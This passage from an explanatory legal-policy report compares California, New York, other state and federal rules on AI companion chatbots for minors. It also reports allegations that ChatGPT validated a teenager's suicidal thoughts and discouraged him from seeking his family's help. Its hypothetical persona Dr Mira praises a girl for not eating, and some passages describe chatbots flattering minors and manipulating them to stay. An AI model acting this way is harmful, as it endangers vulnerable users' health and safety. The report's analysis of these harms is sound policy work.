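Newsom signed that bill on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so his case helps explain why the law kept the broad definition.

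### Determining ages or protecting everyone

Adam's Law repeals the duties that SB 243 imposed for users known to be minors. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must instead determine each user's age or apply the new protections for children to everyone. Operators therefore no longer have fewer duties if they don't ask about age.

Applying the protections to every user would be unattractive for most companion services. It would suit a homework helper much better than a character platform. Unless the operator actually knew he was an adult, the widower who talks to a persona on the example platform every evening could chat for at most two hours a day, and the persona would keep no memory of him. No persona could express romantic interest in any user.

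To determine ages, operators must start with a signal from the user's device. The system comes from a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, whose amended text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. When an adult sets up a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user.
2. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer requests the signal.
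3. The operating system or app store sends back one of four age groups and nothing else: adults, 16- and 17-year-olds, 13- to 15-year-olds, or children under 13.

Once the signal arrives, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age group, even if the developer ignores the signal. The 15-year-old in the example told the platform that she was 19. If her mother entered the girl's real birth date on the girl's phone, the law treats the operator as knowing she is a minor. If the girl borrows her father's tablet, the signal will identify her as an adult, and an operator acting in good faith is not liable for the error.

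A developer with "clear and convincing" internal information that the age signal is wrong must go by that information instead. Companion chatbots collect a lot of information about age because users talk about school and birthdays. The law does not specify whether a remark to Dr Mira about turning 16 on Saturday is enough, but the operator would be unwise to ignore it.

When there is no signal, which is common in web browsers, operators must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed rules under that law accept facial estimation, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement. A company's app can therefore rely on an age that a parent typed in without proof, while its website may have to scan the user's face.

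An operator can also exclude minors. It must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from nearly all the other duties. Some companies may decide that serving teenagers is not worth the extra compliance work, which would create part of the ban that Newsom wanted to avoid.

### Assessing risks before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must also describe the operator's tests and, if the operator relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. The operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

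One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, so the example platform would not need a new one for each persona that a user publishes. It might not need one in July 2027, because the final text mentions only new and substantially modified chatbots. The operator could wait until its next major update. Earlier versions of the bill, summarised by CalMatters (2026), also set a deadline for existing chatbots. The summaries show that legislators also dropped a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk to minors.

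### Limits on what the chatbot does

The law sets defaults for minors that only a parent with a linked account can change:

| Feature | Default for minors |
|---|---|
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off, with exceptions for safety and for users aged 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | Off |
| One continuous session | At most one hour |
| Total chatting per day | At most two hours across the operator's companion chatbots |

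Users aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations if the operator doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to allow memory by default at that age if the operator has effective controls, such as preventing the chatbot from returning to risky subjects. Parents must be able to adjust all four defaults and block access for a child under 16. If no parent links an account, the defaults, which are the strictest settings, stay in place.

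Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling minors that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in them, discouraging breaks, praising them excessively, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or encouraging disordered eating. Dr Mira's praise for the girl who had stopped eating would therefore be a problem under this law, whether or not it counted as manipulation. The operator might also have to remove Dr Mira, at least for minors, because a chatbot may not try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device.

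An inspector could check compliance with most of this list far more easily than with the EU's proposed test of likely emotional dependence, but the list omits some tactics. Linky's slot-machine games, for example, would remain legal under it, although the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked for a ban on unpredictable rewards.

If a minor appears to be in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator must either notify a linked parent or connect the minor directly to a crisis line. If the operator chose the crisis line, Leo's parents might hear nothing on Monday evening. An earlier draft would have required the operator to alert a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk. The final version protects a teenager who is afraid of his parents, but it loses the help other parents could give. After a death or serious self-harm linked to the conversations,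 the operator must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would help a family that later sued.

None of this applies to known adults. A 35-year-old with severe depression still gets only SB 243's notices and crisis protocol.

### Audits and penalties

Large operators need an independent child-safety audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if that is later, and another every two years. They also need one before releasing an update that their own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The operator must send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential, so parents and researchers will see only what the operator includes in its published summary.

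Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit rules, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which applies. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The shorter version will apply if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, as it should. Both versions exempt operators with annual revenue under $500 million until 2032. The example platform, with revenue of $40 million, could serve teenagers for four and a half years under Adam's Law before an independent auditor examined it.

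Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If the example platform had 20,000 Californian minors and negligently left their notifications on, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, two and a half times its annual revenue. A court would probably award much less, but California's penalties are a far greater threat to a small operator than China's fines or the EU AI Act's.

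Children who suffer actual harm can sue too, or a parent can sue for them. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. They can sue over the crisis protocol, the default limits or the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a failure to determine ages or assess risks. There is no minimum award, so with the repeal of SB 243, minors lose its guarantee of at least $1,000 for an injury caused by a missing break reminder.

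### The example platform's timeline

| Date | What changes for the operator |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect. The operator starts counting crisis referrals and sends break reminders to known minors |
| 10 September 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law, which imposes no duties yet |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 243's duties for known minors end. The operator must determine ages or plan to protect everyone, and must request age signals from new app users |
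| Before 1 July 2027 | It must request signals for people who downloaded the app before 2027 |
| 1 July 2027 | The default limits, parental controls, behaviour rules, crisis duties and limits on children's data begin. Risk assessments apply to new releases, and annual reporting starts |

The dates leave a gap that looks like a drafting accident. The repeal has no delayed start, but the protections that replace the old duties do. From January to June 2027, neither law will require the operator to keep explicit images from a 14-year-old or remind her to take a break. SB 243's crisis protocol and general law will still apply, and a sensible operator would keep the old safeguards running.

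### The first year of SB 243

There is almost no direct evidence of how well operators have complied with SB 243. TechNet, a technology trade group, told legislators in mid-2026 that there was "no empirical record" for judging the law, and the first official reports are not due until July 2027.

The best indirect evidence is discouraging. Liao and colleagues found, when the law was already in force, that companion apps rarely referred simulated users to crisis services. However, those users wrote as people in Singapore, so the results do not establish what Californians saw. A regulator could repeat the test from a Los Angeles address at little cost.

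### Objections and replies

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that monitoring chats for suicidal talk under the crisis protocol, and keeping some of them, could conflict with an operator's duties under privacy law. The digital-rights group EFF considers the age-signal law unconstitutional and a threat to users' privacy and speech. The law's supporters reply that the signal is only an age bracket and does not identify anyone, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026). That is a good answer for apps, but it does not help an adult who uses a companion in a browser and must show an identity document to keep the companion's memory.

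The Assembly committee's staff argue that the state can restrict a language model's output without violating free speech because the output does not carry a message chosen by a human. They quote the law professor Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". But Sunstein also accepts that restricting AI speech might violate people's rights. The staff also cite Eugene Volokh and others for the point that a person who carefully crafts a model's output may be speaking through it. A user who has spent weeks writing a persona could make that argument. The ban on telling children that a chatbot is human should be easy to defend. The ban on encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support is more open to challenge, because it concerns what the chatbot expresses and is hard to define.

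A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained mainly that the bill was vague. It said that severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much, and it asked legislators to replace a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a list of specific conduct. Legislators granted part of this request. The final text lists more behaviours, but it also bans praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which still leaves operators unsure what is allowed. If Leo says that Dr Mira is the only one he can talk to, she clearly may not answer that she is all he needs, but it is less clear whether she may say that she is glad he told her.

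TechNet also objected that time limits designed for companion chatbots would apply to general-purpose assistants. A 17-year-old who studies with ChatGPT for three hours could reach the daily limit, though a parent could raise it. Supporters such as the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy reply that protective defaults help parents who cannot keep up with every new control. Both are right. A limit on social conversation alone would be fairer to the student, but the operator would have to classify everything she wrote.

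Startups argued that yearly assessments and audits would cost them disproportionately more than they would cost large companies. The final law addresses most of this complaint by dropping the yearly assessment and delaying audits for small operators. As a result, small companion apps, which may have the weakest safeguards, receive less scrutiny.

### Challenges in court

The court challenges reported so far concern other, related Californian laws. Lecher (2026) reports in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google sued in November 2026 over AB 1709, which restricts features such as personalised feeds for under-16s. The companies rely on the First Amendment and section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Section 230 would be a weaker defence for a chatbot operator because its own model writes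 the replies.

Another case is closer to SB 243. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade group NetChoice wants a federal court to strike down mental-health warning labels on social media, arguing that California cannot force a service to act as a "mouthpiece" for the government. An operator could make the same argument against having to warn that its chatbots may not suit some minors. The argument would be less likely to succeed against the notice that a chatbot is AI, because that notice states a plain fact about the product.

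Adam's Law takes its age checks from the Digital Age Assurance Act and the 2024 social media law, SB 976, so a ruling against either law could also weaken it. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) lists both as due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If a court blocked those provisions, operators would still have to determine users' ages or protect everyone, but would no longer have a settled way to determine ages.

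## New York, the other states and Congress

New York's first companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, eight weeks before California's SB 243, and requires little more than notices and crisis referrals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, which bars twelve chatbot features for minors. Most other states with companion laws have passed rules that fall between these two in strictness. Congress could override all of these state laws, although the proposals so far make an exception for child safety.

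### New York's first law

The first law has a narrower definition than California's. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. Because the law joins the three criteria with "and", an operator could argue that a persona that remembers earlier sessions is outside the law if it never asks how the user feels. The example platform would find it hard to prove that its personas never ask, since users write thousands of them and some are bound to.

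The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. This exclusion helps operators of general-purpose assistants far more than California's, which applies only to chatbots used solely for such purposes.

An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is due at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours if the conversation continues, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702*. These rules give minors no extra protection.

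New York State Senate's *Section 1703 Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation. A year without a crisis protocol could cost the example platform about $5.5 million. The limit doesn't depend on the number of users, so a penalty that seriously threatens a small app would be trivial for Google.

### The twelve features

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the second law with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), an operator may not offer minors a chatbot with design features that do any of the following:

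1. Suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions.
2. State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
3. Present replies as its personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them.
4. Engage in flattery or sycophancy.
5. Ask about or comment on the user's emotions, unprompted, in a way that goes beyond a direct response.
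6. Use health information or personal matters that the user disclosed more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session.
7. Deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings.
8. Simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations.
9. Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol.
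10. Encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, to self-isolate, or not to seek help from professionals or suitable adults.
11. Optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails.
12. Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

The first two items rule out nearly everything on a character platform. A pirate character is human, a vampire has feelings even if it isn't alive, and Dr Mira claims to have a profession and a patient. Labelling the characters as fiction would not solve the problem for the example platform's operator, because the first item also covers fictional characters. The operator would have to keep New York's minors off the platform or give them a plain assistant with no persona.

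The law covers far more than character platforms, applying to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" through a natural-language interface. Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, and few products built on a modern language model meet that condition. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no regulation or ruling has yet settled whether general-purpose assistants are covered, but the wording very likely includes ChatGPT. Unlike California's law, New York's has no exclusion for video games, so it may be illegal to offer a 17-year-old a game with AI characters that converse with players.

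California requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against similar behaviour. New York's definition has no such qualification and applies "at any point" in an interaction. Because language models are unpredictable, no operator can guarantee that a model will never flatter a child. An operator's best defence is to argue that the law bans "design features" and that one stray compliment is a malfunction. This defence would be weak if the operator had trained the model to be charming, or knew about the behaviour and did nothing about it.

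### Flattery, feelings and confidences

The ban on flattery addresses a real problem, since excessive agreement is one of the main complaints in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI. But the law doesn't define flattery. Suppose a 14-year-old in Buffalo shows a chatbot her history essay and it replies that her opening is excellent. Most people would call that feedback if the opening is good, but it is flattery if the opening is mediocre. The operator would therefore need a model that judges schoolwork accurately as well as praising sparingly.

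The technology trade group CCIA (2026) asked Hochul to veto the bill, objecting to wording that covered chatbots that put flattery ahead of a user's safety. The signed text covers all flattery, whether or not it comes ahead of safety, so the objection is now stronger. Either wording would clearly cover Dr Mira's praise for the girl who had stopped eating, which would also break the separate rule on disordered eating.

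The ban on personal opinions is easier to obey but may achieve less. A chatbot that tells the girl "I prefer your second paragraph" presents an opinion as its own, but it could make the same judgment by saying "The second paragraph is clearer". The new wording might make the chatbot seem slightly less like a person, but it would not improve a bad judgment.

Simulated emotion causes more trouble, because ordinary polite phrases often express emotion. Leo, the 15-year-old who told Dr Mira that he was thinking about suicide, might get the reply "I'm so sorry, and I'm worried about you." Both clauses suggest human emotion, and the second could count as an emotional appeal. An operator could instead have the chatbot say that what he describes sounds painful and that a counsellor is available now, which is still kind. It is unknown whether a frightened teenager would respond to that as readily,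 and Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots did not test it.

The memory rule could do the most harm in Leo's case. If he talked about suicide on Monday and opened a new chat on Tuesday, the California and EU versions would let the chatbot use what he had said. New York's version has no safety exception. The 12-hour limit doesn't help, because the ban also covers anything from an earlier session, even one that ended ten minutes ago.

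The operator could argue that the memory ban does not apply here, because the second law states that it does not supersede the first. The first law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and remembering Monday's message would be a sensible way to detect them on Tuesday. However, an operator could also comply with the first law by checking each session separately, so a court might see no conflict and apply the ban as written. The attorney general, who can write rules under the second law, could remove the doubt with a narrow exception.

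"Matters personal to the user" is also vague. The phrase clearly covers a quarrel with a best friend, but it might also cover a pupil's trouble with fractions, in which case a tutoring program could not remember the problem from one session to the next. CCIA warned that the bill would in effect end AI tutoring that adapts to each student, as well as creative writing and special-education tools that motivate pupils through emotion. The point about tutoring is fair, but an operator might address it by storing test scores and nothing the pupil confided. Creative writing is harder to protect, because a student who wants to rehearse *Romeo and Juliet* with a chatbot playing Romeo needs it to portray a human with feelings.

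CCIA also wanted the law to protect only children under 13, and predicted that older teenagers would turn to foreign or underground companions. The move to smaller, often less safe apps in China gives that prediction some support. But CCIA's age limit would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and nearly every teenager in the usage surveys.

In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks the more basic question of "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Legislators addressed one version of this objection, CCIA's criticism of an open-ended ban on simulating companionship. The signed text limits that ban to features that the attorney general has identified in regulations, so operators will know what it covers before they can violate it.

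The law may be easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than California's, because several of its bans concern what a chatbot expresses. If a court struck down the ban on opinions, a severability clause would keep the other eleven bans in force.

### Age checks and penalties in New York

The bans protect minors, but they also apply to anyone whose age the operator has not checked. An operator may offer the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor and has no actual knowledge to the contrary. The widower who talks to a persona every evening could continue only if he proved his age.

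The approved methods come from New York's law on addictive social media feeds, the SAFE for Kids Act. Its final rules take effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). The rules set out how to judge whether a method is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy but don't prescribe a technology, as ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) explains.

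Until those rules apply, operators must follow the chatbot law's own requirements. They may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. They must offer more than one method of determining age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after trying to determine the user's age, unless another law requires them to keep it. An adult in New York is therefore more likely than one using a browser in California to be able to keep using a companion chatbot without giving its operator government identification.

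The signed text takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny cites one news report that gives 1 June instead and notes that the governor's approval memo could change the date. A change is plausible because New York governors sometimes sign a bill after agreeing with legislators to amend it, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act. Operators would still be unwise to rely on the later date.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, restitution and the surrender of profits. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is a feature, a child or a single message. If each child counts as one violation, the maximum penalty for 1,600 New York teenagers would be $40 million, which equals the example platform's annual revenue.

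A court can also order the operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The example platform could lose its fine-tuned model, but it could download the base model again and fine-tune it on lawfully obtained data. A company that had trained its only model from scratch on children's chats would lose much more.

One provision voids contract terms that waive or shift liability, which would invalidate the clauses Rauh and colleagues found that make users responsible for their own safety. Under another, if an operator has split itself into several companies to avoid liability, a court must hold those companies jointly liable.

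Families cannot sue under the law. The bill originally let them, and CCIA (2026) argued in February that this would invite expensive claims based on subjective criteria. That was a reasonable worry, given wording as vague as "flattery". So one office decides which cases to bring, although it must run a website where the public can complain.

### How other states define a companion

By September 2026, twelve states had companion chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them, and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) records how often each requires reminders. These reminders tell a minor that the chatbot is not human, suggest a break, or both. The table combines the two sources and adds New York's second law.

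| State | Chatbots covered | Reminders to minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Those that simulate a relationship | Every 3 hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Those able to sustain a relationship | Every 3 hours | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | Those that sustain a relationship | Every hour | By September 2026 |
| Georgia, Washington | Those that sustain a relationship | Every hour | 2027 |
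| Oregon, Rhode Island | Those that sustain a relationship | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | Every hour | 2027 |
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that simulate human conversation | Every 3 hours | 2027 |
| New York, second law | Any that give ongoing, adaptive replies | None | 1 January 2027 |

The rules in every row cover the example platform. The definitions matter more for a chatbot that people use for company but that wasn't built for it, such as a recipe assistant that a lonely user talks to. If the assistant keeps no memory between sessions, it is probably not covered by a law about sustained relationships but is covered by one about simulated conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools and other narrow uses.

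A broad definition is a good choice if the duties are light. Reminding someone every three hours that a recipe assistant is software takes a company almost no effort. If the duties are heavier, a broad definition can lead a company to stop offering a harmless product to minors.

### Knowing a user's age or estimating it

Most of the twelve laws protect a minor if the operator knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. "Reason to know" is a broader test than SB 243's, which requires knowledge. For example, if the 15-year-old who registered as 19 complains to Dr Mira about her tenth-grade chemistry teacher, the operator has reason to know her age.

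Colorado and Georgia also require operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate age. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach features that generate sexually explicit content. A platform with no sexual role-play might therefore not have to estimate users' ages in Georgia, even if its personas are very affectionate.

Age estimation can burden adults less than an identity check, because it can infer age from the way someone writes and require proof only in doubtful cases. But it means analysing everyone's private conversations for signs of youth. It will also make mistakes, and may require proof from a 30-year-old who loves cartoons but not from a serious 16-year-old.

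Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues think they may shape enforcement. The phrase "commercially reasonable" needs clarifying in rules like these because it doesn't specify how accurate an estimate has to be. A method that a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford might also cost the example platform much of its profit.

### Banning a capability or a tactic

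Connecticut has gone further than any state except New York. Other states require reasonable measures against harmful replies, but Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Its list of prohibited interactions is longer than the lists in the other eleven states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

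Connecticut's rule is close to the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and his concern about a total ban on use by minors applies here too. An operator that has read the safety tests would struggle to argue that harmful replies were unforeseeable. The word "reasonably" leaves some room for interpretation, and a court might consider only failures that are likely in normal use. A cautious operator will still be tempted to exclude minors in Connecticut, which would keep them from using good companion chatbots as well as harmful ones.

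Washington instead requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a child wants to leave, or presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. This rule fits the evidence that chatbots manipulate users who try to leave better than New York's ban on all simulated emotion, because nobody has shown that a chatbot does harm by saying "I'm sorry to hear that".

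Washington also treats a violation as a breach of its Consumer Protection Act, under which injured people can sue. That act compensates only injuries to a person's "business or property", so parents could recover the money their son spent on gifts for a persona but not damages for his depression. Oregon's law, which the governor signed in spring 2026 according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), also includes a private right of action.

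Washington is unusual in requiring operators to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to any user, including adults, that it is human. Several other states prohibit this only with minors.

All twelve states require a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Several extend it beyond suicide and self-harm to severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. An eating-disorder protocol might have caught the girl's promise to Dr Mira that she would not eat until Sunday. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also call on operators to escalate their response when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon requires clinical best practices to guide the response when a user keeps talking about suicide after receiving a helpline number.

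More state laws are likely. Legislators in 37 states had introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Not all bills become law. A chatbot bill was vetoed in Arizona, which sued OpenAI in October. Gluck expects other states to use California and New York as models when their legislatures return in 2027. She told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that California relies on assessments, audits and parental controls, while New York relies on categories of banned behaviour.

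### Chatbots that pose as therapists

Some states regulate therapy chatbots separately. Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first such laws in 2025, and Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as having followed. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) groups the first three laws as prohibiting AI from providing therapy independently, but the laws differ in ways that matter for Dr Mira.

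Illinois bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy, though therapists can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as capable of providing professional mental health care. In both states, the example platform would again argue that it offers entertainment.

That argument is weakest in Utah. The state allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising in the chats and sharing the chats with advertisers. The law covers a chatbot if the company presents it as therapy or if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy. Dr Mira introduces herself as a psychotherapist and discusses people's symptoms, so a reasonable user could well believe she can provide therapy, whatever the operator's advertising says.

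Several companion laws similarly prohibit operators from programming or allowing a chatbot to claim that it is a mental health professional. Because the ban covers "allowing", an operator would find it difficult to blame the user who wrote the persona. Colorado extends the ban to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and lawyers. The example platform could comply by blocking professional titles in character descriptions, but a persona called "Mira, a good listener" might behave exactly as one with a professional title would.

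These laws protect people from trusting a false credential, but they are less successful at separating good help from bad. A ban could cover a carefully tested program that leads users through breathing exercises if its maker describes it as therapy, even though the program might be worth having for someone who can't afford a therapist. An untested companion that encourages a depressed man to stay at home could avoid the ban if it is marketed as a friend.

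The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could in principle do this sorting, because it reviews evidence that medical devices are safe and effective. As in the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. But the FDA chooses not to regulate low-risk products that promote only general wellness, such as apps that help users relax or manage stress.

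In November 2025 the FDA's advisers on digital health met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised. It had cleared apps with fixed lessons, such as Rejoyn, which adults with depression use alongside their normal treatment. Every patient in a trial gets the same fixed lessons, but a language model can give two patients different advice and may change when its developer updates it. A company would have to show that updated versions are as safe as the one it tested.

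Under Adam's Law in California, a chatbot may try to diagnose or treat a child's mental health only if it is a regulated medical device. With no authorised device of this kind, no chatbot would qualify for the exception, and the rule would be a complete ban.

### Bills in Congress

The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would prohibit companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to verify the age of every user with an account. Chatbots would have to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged minors towards suicide or sexual conduct could face a criminal fine of up to $100,000.

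The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. A teenager could still use a homework assistant, but the example platform would have to close the accounts of all its American minors. This rule is simpler to enforce than New York's list because an inspector only has to check whether minors can get in. It would also treat a well-designed companion the same as one that sends children messages urging them not to leave.

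Other bills had advanced further by late August 2026. According to Gluck and Fryc, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, a different measure from the EU proposal of the same name. The House bill would require chatbots to tell all users every three hours that they are not human. Senate committees had approved Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would both restrict chatbots in more ways than the House bill. Cruz's bill would require the non-human notice for all users, while Markey's would require it only for minors.

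When Hochul signed New York's law two months later, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. Little time remains before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then will lapse. Its supporters would have to reintroduce it and repeat the committee stage and the votes.

### Overriding state laws

A federal law could set a minimum standard and let New York keep its twelve bans, or it could forbid states to regulate the same subject, which is called pre-emption. Pre-emption would stop states from requiring more than the federal standard. Under a pre-emptive law that required only a notice every three hours, the example platform could switch Dr Mira's memory and affection back on for a 15-year-old in Albany.

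Companies have a fair argument for a single standard. The example platform may have to give a minor hourly reminders in Connecticut, estimate her age in Colorado and remove her personas in New York. A large developer can maintain a version for each state, but a company with 45 employees may apply the strictest rules everywhere or stop operating in several states. This argument supports making the rules uniform but doesn't justify weakening them, and the states acted because Congress had not.

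In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after critics objected that it would block protections for children, among other things.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump turned instead to an executive order. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress has so far passed few statutes on chatbots that a state law could conflict with.

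The order also directed officials to draft a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions that include child safety. That exception applies to the proposed bill and does not formally stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Suing would probably be awkward for the administration, since both parties support such laws. Republicans introduced 46% of the chatbot bills counted in Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Democrats introduced 53%.

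How much would survive depends on the wording of the exception. New York's second law and most of Adam's Law are about minors, so a general exception for child safety should preserve them. An operator could still object that New York restricts every adult who hasn't passed an age check. A narrower exception for child-protection laws that apply to all products would save a state's ban on sexual images of children but not a law written specifically for chatbots.

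Rules that protect adults would be at greater risk under either version. New York's first law, SB 243's crisis protocol and Washington's ban on claiming to be human apply to users of all ages. If these rules no longer applied, the 35-year-old with severe depression would lose the few protections he has under state companion laws, while a 17-year-old talking to the same persona would keep hers.

Operators can't wait for Congress to decide, because New York's second law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.
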